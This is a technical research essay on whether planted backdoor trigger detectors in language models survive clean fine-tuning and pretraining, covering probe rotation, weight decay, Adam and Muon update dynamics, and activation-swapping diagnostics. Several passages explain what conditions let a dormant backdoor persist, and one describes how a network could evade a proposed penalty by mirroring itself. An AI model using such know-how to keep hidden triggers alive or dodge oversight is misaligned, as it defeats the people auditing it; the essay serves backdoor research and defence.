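Like a silent detector, a linear probe has fixed weights and a fixed threshold that don't adjust when the model trains further. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model ("distillation"), and the other was the developer's own chat model. Tsatsos also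 measured the angle θ by which the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had turned. The table uses 10 cos θ to calculate what the running detector's response would be. Layers varied between test runs, so the table gives the median.

| Base model | Layer | Turn after distillation | Response | Turn after chat training | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18 | 34.9° | 8.2 | 33.6° | 8.3 |
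| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 35.1° | 8.2 | 24.2° | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40 | 31.2° | 8.6 | 17.4° | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43 | 30.5° | 8.6 | 17.1° | 9.6 |

The running detector would still fire in all eight cases, but distillation would leave only 0.2 to 0.6 of its margin of 2. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation between the classes, more than the 82 to 86% that the angles predict if rotation were the only cause of loss. Some of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it has no effect on the score.

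Tsatsos scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a harmful prompt ranks above a harmless one. AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 across the eight successors. But AUC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't measure whether a detector's threshold is still in the right place. At the original threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts in the base models, and 38 to 68% in the distilled ones. A similar shift in a trigger detector would increase its false alarms.

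Unrelated directions, such as the one for prompt length, turned by comparable amounts, so a trigger's direction might turn too. Reinforcement learning alone hardly changed the internal values, which had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with those before training, an angle of at most about 1°. Some of the larger angles may be measurement error. *Geometric Evolution Maps* found that two independent estimates of one direction differ by about 14°. However, Tsatsos used the same prompts for both models, which should cancel much of this error.

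For planted triggers, Tsatsos cites Anthropic's finding that probe directions carried over well between models with different hidden goals if they had the same base model. That comparison did not test a single model before and after clean training.

### Small turns and units with thresholds

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model, while keeping a sparse autoencoder fixed. A sparse autoencoder is a large set of separately trained units that each respond when one feature passes a threshold. The table shows the results after 2,000 examples of a logical-reasoning task. A cosine of 1 means no change in direction.

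| Layer | Cosine of internal values | Equivalent turn | Cosine of autoencoder outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 5° | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 7° | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 16° | 0.557 |

Small changes in the internal values made large differences to the units that read them, especially near the end of the network. The comparison includes units close to their thresholds, so it doesn't show that strongly active units fell silent. A 16° turn would leave the running detector with a response of 9.6 but bring the two-stage detector to its limit. A few very large internal values can also dominate the cosine and hide larger turns in particular features.

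Other autoencoder results are more reassuring. In tests that Tsatsos reviews, an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat version itself, though the same approach worked poorly for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of autoencoder features at layer 25. A detector's chance of still working may therefore depend on whether the new task uses the features the detector reads.

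The amount the weights change may not predict how badly the detector is damaged. Jučas (2025), in *Evaluating Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks Trained with Continual Backpropagation*, found that forgetting in a small image classifier with ReLU units closely followed changes in activity but had no consistent relation to changes in the weights.

### Refusal as a natural example

Refusal of harmful requests is another check that ordinary training data rarely set off. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA2, LLaMA3 and Qwen2 on reasoning problems and general dialogue for ten passes through the data. The direction associated with refusal moved steadily away from its starting point in all three models. It moved most during the first pass, and the drift was consistently strong in the deeper layers.

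The models also became less likely to refuse. Penalizing changes in how strongly the training examples registered along the original direction reduced both the drift and the loss of refusals. This is the best evidence that drift can disable a rarely used check. But the penalty also restricts training in other ways, and the refusal machinery may be active on ordinary prompts.

Drift is a less convincing explanation for why the Latin trigger in Pythia faded during the last 995 steps of pretraining. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that in a smaller, 410-million-parameter Pythia model, feature directions at layer 4 kept moving after their meanings had settled, but stabilised late in pretraining. Directions should therefore have been fairly still when the Latin trigger faded. However, the five batches of poisoned text that planted the trigger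 may have shifted the representations, and clean training may have shifted them back.

### Is this gradient pressure at all?

Upstream drift puts no gradient pressure on the detector, because the data gradient for w, b and a stays at zero. It can still put pressure on the trigger, because the earlier layers' share of G_T·G_C in the accounting identity for a clean update can be negative while the detector's share is zero.

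Noise can lower the response in a way the identity does not capture. When w and x_T are perfectly aligned, a very small turn has no first-order effect on the response, so the inner product is zero. But the response falls roughly with the square of the angle, so random turns in any direction lower it.

Anyone who uses the trigger sees the same result, but the detector survives and could work again if its input recovered. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports a partial parallel. After fine-tuning taught a model to accept harmful requests, the researchers computed the direction that still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding that direction to the internal values for harmless requests made the model refuse them, so at least part of the refusal mechanism was intact.

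### Swapping activations to locate the fault

An experimenter can test whether upstream drift or damage to the detector is responsible by swapping values between the old and new models. Before clean training, they save the values that reach the detector on triggered text, and after training they feed these to the new detector. If it fires on the old values but not on the current ones, the problem is upstream. The reverse swap feeds current values to the old detector. The table shows how far the response exceeds the threshold in three versions of the running example.

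| Change during clean training | Old values, current detector | Current values, old detector | Current values, current detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_T turns by 40° | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Threshold rises to 10.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| x_T turns by 26° and threshold rises to 9.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

In the last row, the detector fires in both swaps and fails only when the two changes combine. Recording only whether it fires would miss this, so the experiment should measure the margin.

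Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used similar methods to find out why further training made language models worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text. In two models with saved versions from each training stage, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another, and also copied internal values between versions. The weights responsible were in the early layers. But from the middle of the network onwards, copying the values at the positions after the text transferred the change, while copying the values at the text's own positions did not. A change in early weights can therefore affect a later judgement without acting through the later representation of the text.

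For a trigger, the experimenter should swap the values at every position the detector reads and record the detector's own output, because the old values also carry information past the detector to later layers, which might produce the payload by another route. In a model like Gaperon-8B, the result would also depend on the layer at which the values are swapped. Its detector occupies layers 3 to 7, so inserting old values before layer 3 tests the whole detector, while old values inserted at layer 5 already contain some of the results the old detector computed.

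## The case that weight decay does the erasing

Weight decay shrinks weights even when they receive no gradient, so it can weaken a ReLU detector that has never fired. False alarms, shared weights and drift, by contrast, can weaken a trigger only if clean data produce a gradient somewhere in the network. At typical pretraining settings, weight decay can disable a silent detector within several thousand updates. In fine-tuning, the learning rate and the decay are usually so small that the effect is negligible.

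### The "use it or lose it" debate

A commenter on *Training Trace Priors* expected weight decay to remove unused weights, an idea they called "use it or lose it". Decay shrinks these weights towards zero because no gradient counteracts it.

Adam Jermyn, the essay's author, suggested two ways a check might survive weight decay. The commenter objected to one of them, a check whose location depends on the input, because the weights that choose the location would also do nothing for the training loss, so decay would remove them. The commenter also questioned why training would build many copies of a check when each copy adds to the penalty on the weights.

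Jermyn's last example needs no special weights to choose where the check runs. Suppose a network has learned to work as an interpreter, a stack of similar blocks that each run one line of an internal program. Some inputs take more passes through a loop than others, so the block that runs the check varies with the input. Training on clean data maintains every block, because each one regularly runs other lines.

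This protects the blocks, but the network also has to store the line. If the weights that store it are used only to evaluate a condition that is never true in training, changing them has no effect on clean outputs, so decay can shrink them. The interpreter therefore helps only if the stored line shares its weights with something useful.

### How fast a silent weight shrinks

Most developers of language models use decoupled decay, which shrinks the weights separately from the gradient update. (A penalty that passes through the Adam training rule behaves differently.) With no data gradient, t updates leave

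weight = starting weight × (1 − ηλ)ᵗ ≈ starting weight × e^(−ηλt).

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for pretraining. With a learning rate η of 0.0003, decay removes 0.003% of a weight at each update, so half is gone after about 23,000 updates and 95% after 100,000. Plausible values for fine-tuning are η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.01. With these, 3,000 updates remove 0.03% of the weight, and halving it would take almost 7 million.

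Decay depends on the number of updates rather than the number of tokens, so a developer who doubles the batch size and keeps everything else the same halves the decay per token. Many developers also fine-tune only a small set of added weights and freeze the rest, and decay doesn't shrink a detector in the frozen weights.

Rounding can have the same effect. The number format bfloat16 keeps only 7 bits for the fraction, so neighbouring values are 0.4 to 0.8% apart. If a developer stores the weights only in this format and rounds to the nearest value, a decay of 0.003% disappears at every update. Large training runs commonly avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights.

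Weight decay is therefore unlikely to explain why the Latin trigger faded in Pythia over 995 updates at the end of pretraining. Even at η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, that many updates would remove only 3% of a silent weight, and learning rates are usually much lower so late in a run.

### Does the threshold shrink too?

In the running example, the trigger gives w·x = 10 and the threshold b is 8. If the threshold is exempt from decay, the detector stops firing when w has shrunk to 80% of its original size, which takes about 7,400 updates at the pretraining values. If the threshold decays at the same rate as w, w·x − b shrinks but never changes sign, so the detector keeps firing with a weaker output. The table assumes that the payload weight a decays in both cases.

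| Updates | Size of decayed weights | Output on the trigger, threshold exempt | Output on the trigger, threshold decays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 3,500 | 90% | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| 7,440 | 80% | 0 | 6.4 |
| 23,100 | 50% | 0 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 0 | 0.02 |

The weaker output can still make a payload word more likely. If it adds directly to the word's score, it multiplies the word's odds by about 22,000 at the start and by 12 after 23,100 updates.

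As the detector shrinks, false alarms on clean inputs become rarer if the threshold is fixed, but stay exactly as frequent if the threshold shrinks too. In the second case, they continue to produce a data gradient, though a smaller payload weight makes it weaker.

Many recent language models have no separate thresholds. A unit in such a model can still have an effective threshold if part of x is nearly the same on every input and the weights on that part are negative. Those weights belong to w, so decay shrinks them at the same rate as the rest of w, and the last column of the table applies.

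### Detectors with several layers

Weight decay shrinks the output of a chain of layers faster than it shrinks a single weight. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use the fact that in a network with κ layers of ReLU units and no thresholds, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c to the power κ. The detector in the running example has two layers, w and a, so if its threshold decays too, its output halves in about 11,600 updates, instead of the 23,100 a single weight takes. With ten layers, 10,000 updates would reduce the output to 5% of its original value.

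Exempting thresholds from weight decay makes a chain even more fragile. In the two-stage detector from the discussion of drift, the second unit reads the first unit's output of 10 and has a threshold of 8. If the second unit reads that output with a weight of 1 that also decays, its input drops to 8 after about 1,000 updates, when all the weights have shrunk by 3%. A detector like this could fail within the length of the Pythia experiment, but only at a higher learning rate than is usual at the end of a run.

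Masip and colleagues suggest that depth also matters because keeping a feature's direction requires consistent weights in all the layers that compute it, whereas any single layer can shorten the feature's vector. They therefore expect fading to be more common than rotation in deep networks under gradient pressure. They also note that weight decay removes the protection that features absent from a new task otherwise have in their one-layer model.

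Normalisation layers don't prevent this, because clean data maintain the active features and the trigger's share of the total falls.

### What current training recipes cover

Developers routinely apply weight decay to the large matrices in a network's attention and feed-forward blocks, which contain the weights w and a. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, applies it with λ = 0.1 to the matrices and the normalisation weights. It exempts biases (which act as thresholds), scaling factors, the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors, and the final layer that predicts the next token.

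The report gives enough detail to calculate how much a weight shrinks once it stops receiving any gradient from the data. Training used 45 trillion tokens, about 100 million per update. The learning rate stayed at 0.00026 until 28 trillion tokens, fell to a tenth of that by 40 trillion, and then remained constant. The table shows how much of the weight would be left at the end of training, depending on when the gradient stopped.

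| Silent from | Left at the end of pretraining |
|---|---|
| The start | 0.01% |
| 28 trillion tokens | 16% |
| 40 trillion tokens | 88% |

The detector in the running example, which needs 80% of w to work, would survive if it stopped firing during the last 5 trillion tokens. But the model has smooth gates, so few of its weights are likely to have a data gradient of exactly zero.

DeepSeek trains most of the matrices with Muon, a rule that computes the update for a whole matrix at once. The algorithm in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, so the decay arithmetic is the same. *Aurora* (2026) reports a group of neurons in Muon-trained models that persistently received small gradients and small updates, so little would offset the decay in those neurons.

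Other recipes differ mainly in their exemptions:

- *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also uses λ = 0.1 but exempts the normalisation weights, along with the embeddings and the output layer.
- *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives a reason for exempting normalisation weights, which is that decay on them can make training unstable.
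- *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) applies decay to everything except the gains, the multipliers in normalisation layers.
- *Olmo 3* (2025) exempts the embeddings.

Exempting embeddings from weight decay helps preserve a trigger made of rare tokens. If a token never occurs in the clean data, its input vector gets no gradient and no decay, so the first layer receives the same vector as before.

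A newer kind of component could protect a trigger detector more fully. *The COUNT* (2026) adds tables with learned entries for particular sequences of two or three tokens. Training updates only the entries that the current text looks up, and no decay applies to them. DeepSeek's model has similar tables, also without decay. A detector stored in such an entry would be safe from decay. It would also be safe from ordinary text unless a common sequence shared its entry, which can happen because the tables use hashing to assign several sequences to the same entry. Training on that common sequence would then apply a data gradient to the detector.

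Decay also slows when the learning rate falls. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), λ is again 0.1, and the learning rate drops from 0.0005 to 0.000005. A weight that receives no gradient would halve in about 14,000 updates at the higher rate and about 1.4 million at the lower.

Future models may use stronger decay. Han and colleagues varied λ in pretraining and then fine-tuned the models on reasoning tasks. Models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter did best with λ = 1.0, and one pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter did best with λ = 0.3. At λ = 1.0 and η = 0.0003, the running detector with an exempt threshold would fail after about 740 updates.

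### When the weights are also in use

Jermyn's reply about shared weights is correct for a weight that clean data hold in place. Suppose the clean loss is lowest when a weight v has the value v*, and rises as ½k(v − v*)² on either side. Under plain gradient descent, the data gradient and the decay balance at

v = v* × k / (k + λ).

With λ = 0.1, a curvature k of 0.4 keeps the weight at 80% of v*, and a curvature of 0.1 keeps it at half, so a weight doesn't have to be very useful to survive. But the weight is held at a value that suits the clean data, which may not suit the trigger.

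It is also not enough for each individual weight to be in use. Decay shrinks w along every direction, and clean data can't rebuild the part along a direction that only the trigger uses, even if every number in w helps with some clean input. (Adam's separate rescaling of each slope can make updates stray from the clean directions.)

Suppose that 6 of the trigger's response of 10 comes from directions that clean data maintain, and 4 comes from a direction of its own. With an exempt threshold of 8, the detector fails when the 4 has decayed to 2. This takes about 23,000 updates, compared with 7,400 if the whole response decayed. If clean data maintained a response of more than 8, decay would never disable the detector. Sharing directions with common features can therefore protect a detector from decay, but training on those features can then change it directly.

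### Would turning decay off protect the detector?

Removing weight decay might not preserve the detector, because active weights tend to grow without decay. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compares language models with 124 million parameters, trained with and without decay. When the learning rate of the model without decay was adjusted so that the ratio of learning rate to overall weight size matched the other run, the training loss followed the same course, as long as training used full numerical precision. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports the same for a Llama model of that size. Because the weights kept growing, the matched learning rate had to climb to about 0.04 before its final decline.

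In the run without decay, a silent weight would keep its size while the active weights around it grew. If a normalisation layer follows, the silent weight's contribution would shrink as a share of the total, just as it does when decay shrinks the weight itself. In an idealised network where only the direction of the weights matters, matched runs would reduce that share by exactly the same amount. Real language models are only partly like this, and neither group studied silent weights. An experimenter who turns off decay and still sees a trigger fade should check whether the other weights have grown.

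### Circuits that have faded under decay

The best-known evidence that weight decay can remove a circuit comes from "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Varma and colleagues explain this as competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. Both fit the training data, but the general circuit can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights. Decay therefore favours the general circuit, and the memorising circuit weakens as the general one takes over.

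They predicted that the change could also reverse, because memorising a few examples takes little weight. They took networks that had learned the general method and trained them further on a much smaller dataset. The networks went back to memorising and did badly on new examples. Like clean fine-tuning, this "ungrokking" removes an ability that the new data don't require.

In these experiments, however, both circuits were active on the training data, and either could replace the other. A dormant detector contributes nothing on clean data that another circuit could replace. Weight decay also need not eliminate the less efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, the best weight for that circuit can be zero or just smaller than the other circuit's, depending on the number of layers.

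*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) continued training a network that had already grokked a task, using four settings of weight decay. The network kept its general method when decay was turned off. With decay on, the weights moved a long way, but the network's output hardly changed. Training on clean data can evidently preserve what an active circuit does while decay compresses its weights, but it does not preserve a detector that is silent on those data.

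In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained on addition modulo 31 ended up with 92 nearly unused neurons, whose outgoing weights were less than a tenth of the layer's average. Decay passed through Adam in this experiment, and multiplying a neuron's gradient and decay by the same factor gave the same result, so the outcome depended on the ratio of gradient to decay. For a silent detector, that ratio is zero. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) similarly predicts from theory that a circuit will last to the end of training only if it keeps receiving some gradient.

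Evidence from language models suggests that weight decay contributes to forgetting but is seldom the only cause. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), a model forgot test questions sooner when decay was stronger, but it always forgot them faster than decay alone would predict, and it forgot them even without decay. The questions resembled other text in the training data, so the weights that stored them probably received gradients too. Nobody in these studies isolated a circuit that stayed inactive throughout and measured it as it shrank.

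### Other penalties

The commenter on *Training Trace Priors* thought an L1 penalty would remove unused weights more thoroughly. L1 shrinks a weight by a fixed amount at each update, while ordinary weight decay shrinks it by a fixed fraction, so under L1 an unused weight reaches zero in finite time. If both penalties initially shrink the weight at the same rate, with ηλ = 0.00003, L1 eliminates it after about 33,000 updates, when ordinary decay would have left 37%.

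L1 also removes small weights first. If a detector's w has length 2, it could consist of a single weight of 2 or 4,096 weights of about 0.03 each. Ordinary decay shrinks both versions equally fast, but L1 would erase the spread-out version 64 times sooner. Spreading a check over many weights, as Jermyn suggested, therefore makes it more vulnerable to L1 unless clean data maintain those weights.

*Learning to Forget* (2026) argues that a single fixed decay rate poorly suits learning from changing data, and proposes FADE, a method that learns a separate rate for each weight. FADE uses gradients to adjust the rates, so it would probably be poor at determining whether a weight that gets little or no gradient is worth keeping.

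A penalty on activity is more likely to protect a ReLU detector than to erase it. While the detector is silent, it has no activity to penalise, so the penalty's gradient is zero. When a false alarm occurs, the penalty raises the threshold, which reduces the margin but makes later false alarms rarer. The penalty can also silence more units, as it did in Cetin and colleagues' models.

Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values in the network to zero during training, has no direct effect on a silent unit because its output is already zero. But dropping values in x makes w·x vary more. In the running example, with w spread over many dimensions, dropping 10% of the values and scaling up the rest to compensate raises the standard deviation of w·x from 2 to about 2.1. This more than doubles the rate of false alarms, so dropout could increase the data gradient on the detector.

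Jermyn's proposal targets unused parts directly. He first considered penalising any logic gate whose output was not evenly split between true and false, but this would also penalise useful parts that handle rare inputs, such as a separate circuit for dogs when dogs are less common than cats in the training data. His revised version requires each gate to output true and false at least q times each over the last N examples, with q much smaller than N.

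A commenter showed how a network could satisfy the stricter version without losing its hidden behaviour. It could contain a mirror image of itself in which every neuron does the opposite, and choose at random which half to use, so that every neuron fires half the time. Jermyn replied that a penalty on size would discourage such doubling, but that smaller tricks might need only a few extra gates. The commenter also noted that the revised rule doesn't look differentiable, so gradient descent can't apply it as it stands. Jermyn suggested making separate changes to the weights, and agreed that an evolutionary search would be cleaner.

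The rule would also miss the running detector, because the detector's false alarms alone would satisfy a requirement of q = 10 in a million inputs, even though the trigger has never appeared.

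## Does a tiny gradient mean a tiny change?

A small gradient makes a small change under plain gradient descent, but often not under Adam, the training rule behind most language models. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's own recent size, so a weight that receives only rare, tiny gradients can move about as far as any other. With Adam, the gradients that false alarms and smooth gates produce in a dormant detector during clean training can therefore matter even if they are small.

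### How Adam sets the size of a step

Let G be the slope of the loss for one weight, averaged over the batch. Plain gradient descent changes the weight by −ηG, so a slope a millionth as large moves it a millionth as far. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, as Kingma and Ba proposed in *Adam* (2014):

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)G

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)G²

new weight = old weight − η·m/(√v + ε)

The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. If G is the same at every update, m settles at G and √v at the size of G, so the weight moves by η per update whether G is 1 or 0.0001.

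Now suppose the slope has been zero for so long that m and v have both decayed to zero. The slope is then G for one update and returns to zero.

1. At that update, m = (1 − β₁)G and √v = √(1 − β₂)·|G|.
2. After k more updates, m has shrunk by a factor β₁ᵏ and √v by a factor β₂^(k/2).
3. |G| cancels when Adam divides m by √v, so the size of the step at that point is η·(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂)·(β₁/√β₂)ᵏ.
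4. Each step is a fixed fraction of the one before, so the steps add up to

total = η · (1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂) · 1/(1 − β₁/√β₂).

With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the total is 3.16 × 10.05 ≈ 32η. With β₂ = 0.95, it is 0.447 × 13.05 ≈ 5.8η. The first step contributes at most a tenth of the total, and the rest comes from later steps with no false alarm.

The lower figure applies to most large models. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) lists β₂ = 0.95 for Llama 2 and 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2, and 0.999 as the PyTorch default. Fine-tuning with the default gives the higher figure, but only later in the run. Adam's averages start at zero in a new run, and its correction for this limits the weight change from a false alarm at update 100 to about 10η.

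In the running example, a false alarm gives the loss a slope of −1 with respect to the threshold b, and averaging over a million tokens reduces that to −10⁻⁶. Plain gradient descent with η = 0.01 then raises b by 10⁻⁸. Adam with η = 10⁻⁵ and β₂ = 0.95 raises it by about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 5,500 times as much, even though its learning rate is a thousand times smaller.

### Rare per token, common per update

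These totals are for isolated gradients, but false alarms can be rare among tokens without being rare among updates. At 3.2 false alarms per 100,000 tokens, a batch of a million tokens contains about 32. If a feature is active on a share p of inputs, the probability that it is active on at least one input in a batch of B is 1 − (1 − p)ᴮ, the general formula used in *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (Everett and Paquette, 2026). The table uses this formula to show the share of updates with at least one false alarm for the bell curve of the running example.

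| Tokens per update | Threshold at 8 | Threshold at 10 | Threshold at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 87% | 1.9% | 0.006% |
| 1 million | practically 100% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 4 million | practically 100% | 68% | 0.4% |

If a fraction q of updates have slope G and the rest have zero slope, m averages qG and v averages qG². The weight then moves by about η√q per update, whereas under plain gradient descent the average movement is proportional to q. A slope that appears in one update out of 100 therefore moves the weight a tenth as far as one that appears in every update. The movement per false alarm is about η/√q, which grows as false alarms become rarer, up to the limit of 32η or 5.8η. Once every update contains a false alarm, more of them add little, because the threshold already moves by about η per update.

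For a single number such as b, that is slow. At η = 0.00001, 3,000 updates raise the threshold by 0.03, which hardly affects a margin of 2. But Adam gives every number in w a step of its own. Suppose that w and the trigger's values are spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. In any one dimension, the 32 false alarms in a batch barely agree on a direction, so m/√v is about 0.35 instead of 1. The trigger's value in each dimension is 5/64, and the steps on average all lower the response to it:

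0.35η × 4,096 × 5/64 ≈ 110η per update.

Over 3,000 updates at η = 0.00001, this would remove about 1.5 of the margin of 2, even allowing for false alarms becoming rarer as w shrinks. By the earlier estimate, plain gradient descent would remove 0.02. A more selective detector would still lose little, because its false alarms are rarer. With a threshold of 12 and a matching rise in the response to the trigger, the run would contain about three false alarms, and the margin would shrink by about 0.004.

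The calculation assumes that false alarms are the unit's only source of gradient. If a weight also receives gradients from ordinary text, those larger gradients determine √v, and a false alarm moves the weight by a total of η·|G|/√v. If √v is 1,000 times |G|, the total is a thousandth of η. Adam therefore amplifies rare gradients most in a nearly silent ReLU unit, where the zero-gradient argument seemed strongest, and least in weights that the detector shares with common features. With a smooth gate, the small gradients that leak through on ordinary inputs can dominate √v, and Adam then amplifies them.

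Long periods of zero gradient may be unusual in current models. Miahi and Belilovsky measured gradients during reinforcement learning of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and found that about 99% were non-zero at every step.

### Averaging, clipping and the epsilon floor

Under Adam, dividing by the number of tokens to average over the batch does not suppress a rare gradient, because any constant factor in the gradient cancels in the update.

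Clipping scales down the whole gradient when its overall length exceeds a limit. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* used a limit of 0.5. For an isolated slope, clipping shrinks m and √v by the same factor, so the total movement stays the same. If the slope recurs, clipped updates count for less than unclipped ones.

When √v is far below the constant ε, Adam divides by ε alone, so the total movement is η|G|/ε, which is proportional to the slope again. For an isolated slope, √v is only 3% of |G| with β₂ = 0.999 and 22% with β₂ = 0.95, so ε begins to matter while |G| is still well above it. The table gives the total movement with ε = 10⁻⁸.

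| Averaged slope | Plain gradient descent | Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | Adam, β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴η | 32η | 5.8η |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶η | 24η | 5.5η |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷η | 7.6η | 3.6η |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸η | 0.97η | 0.85η |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰η | 0.01η | 0.01η |

Real gradients can be this small. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) found that the typical gradient in its largest model, at the highest learning rate, had fallen to about the default ε, after which the updates shrank. Averaging over a batch helps make gradients this small, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports lowering ε to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ for that reason.

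A tiny gradient can mean a tiny change if the detector acts directly on the score of a very unlikely payload word, because its gradient could be far below the floor. If the word's probability is one in a million, the threshold's gradient on a false alarm is 0.000005, or 5 × 10⁻¹² after averaging over a million tokens, and the threshold moves by only 0.0005η.

But developers have reasons to lower the floor. In *Small-scale proxies*, reducing ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, and *FAdam* (2024) also recommends a smaller ε for large language models. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) proposes a version of Adam with no ε. With ε = 10⁻¹⁵, the slope of 5 × 10⁻¹² would again move the threshold by the full 5.8η.

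If the trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, rounding only delays small changes. Miahi and Belilovsky found that at a learning rate of 0.000003, an update left about 99% of weights unchanged after they were rounded to bfloat16 for the next pass through the network. A weight of 0.05 has to move by roughly 0.0002 before its rounded value changes, which takes about 65 steps of 0.000003 each.

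### An L2 penalty that passes through Adam

An older alternative to decoupled decay adds ½λ·θ² to the loss for each weight θ, which adds λθ to that weight's gradient. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) points out that Adam then rescales λθ together with the data gradient, so weights with large typical gradients shrink by a smaller fraction than others.

In the extreme case, a weight is fully silent and its only gradient is the L2 penalty's λθ. Both m and √v are then close to λθ in size, so λ cancels when Adam divides one by the other, and the weight moves towards zero by about η per update. At η = 0.0003, a weight of 0.05 reaches zero in about 170 updates, or slightly more because √v still reflects the larger gradients from earlier steps. Decoupled decay with λ = 0.1 and the same η would take 23,000 updates to halve the weight.

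If the detector's w consists of 4,096 numbers of about 0.03 each, w loses the critical fifth of its length in about 20 updates at this learning rate, or about 600 at a fine-tuning rate of 0.00001. Applying the penalty to the threshold as well does not keep the detector working, because each update shrinks every number by the same amount. A threshold of 8 hardly changes in the time it takes the small numbers in w to reach zero.

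A little noise in the data gradient slows this greatly, because noise enlarges √v without pushing the weight in any consistent direction. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average step is

η·λθ/√(λ²θ² + σ²).

| Noise compared with the penalty's initial slope | Updates to halve a weight of 0.05 at η = 0.0003 |
|---|---|
| None | 83 |
| Equal | 140 |
| 10 times as large | 1,160 |
| 100 times as large | 11,600 |

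With λ = 0.0001, the penalty's slope is 0.000005, so even weak activity on clean data could produce gradient noise that large. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) finds a similar dependence in active weights: the size at which they settle depends on the size of their gradients under Adam with an L2 penalty, but not under decoupled decay.

Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a small image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and counted the silent filters, those that never activated on any training image. At similar test error, about 70% of filters were silent under Adam with an L2 penalty, 40% under Adam with decoupled weight decay, and none under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is plain gradient descent on random batches. With Adam and no penalty, 3% were silent.

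Their explanation is that a filter that responds to few images rarely gets a gradient from the data, while the penalty acts at every update. Adam also learned more selective filters, which would explain why it silenced many even with decoupled decay. The same imbalance would affect a dormant detector. But these filters fell silent while the network was still learning its task. The effect of the L2 penalty under Adam also shrank to 47% on a version with 100 classes and vanished on the much larger ImageNet.

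### Muon

Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix M, without keeping a separate history for each weight. It then decomposes M into independent directions and their sizes, M = UΣVᵀ, and uses UVᵀ as the update, so all the directions have the same size.

This treats a quiet neuron differently than Adam does. In the feed-forward matrices that hold a unit's w, each neuron is one row and there are more rows than columns. *Aurora* proves that if a neuron's row in M has length e, its row in the update has length at most e/σ, where σ is the smallest size in Σ. A neuron with a gradient far below σ therefore gets a small update, however long it has been quiet.

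The paper looked for such neurons in Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model, by checking which had both little activity and very small updates. About 5,630 of its 524,288 neurons qualified, nearly all in the first ten layers, and 99.8% of them were the same on web text, code and mathematics. In the first layer of another model, Laguna-XS.2, 28% of neurons qualified. The paper concludes that these neurons contribute little to the network, although some could be dormant detectors, as with the dead neurons in OPT.

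The protection depends on the shape of the matrix. If M is square and Muon computes the update exactly, every row of the update has length 1, so even a tiny row of M gets a full-sized step. In practice, Muon approximates the update, which can leave very small directions too small. Muon also helps with rare data because it evens out the directions. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that Muon learns rare classes better than Adam does. A rare pattern with its own direction can therefore benefit from Muon, while a quiet neuron in a tall matrix does not.

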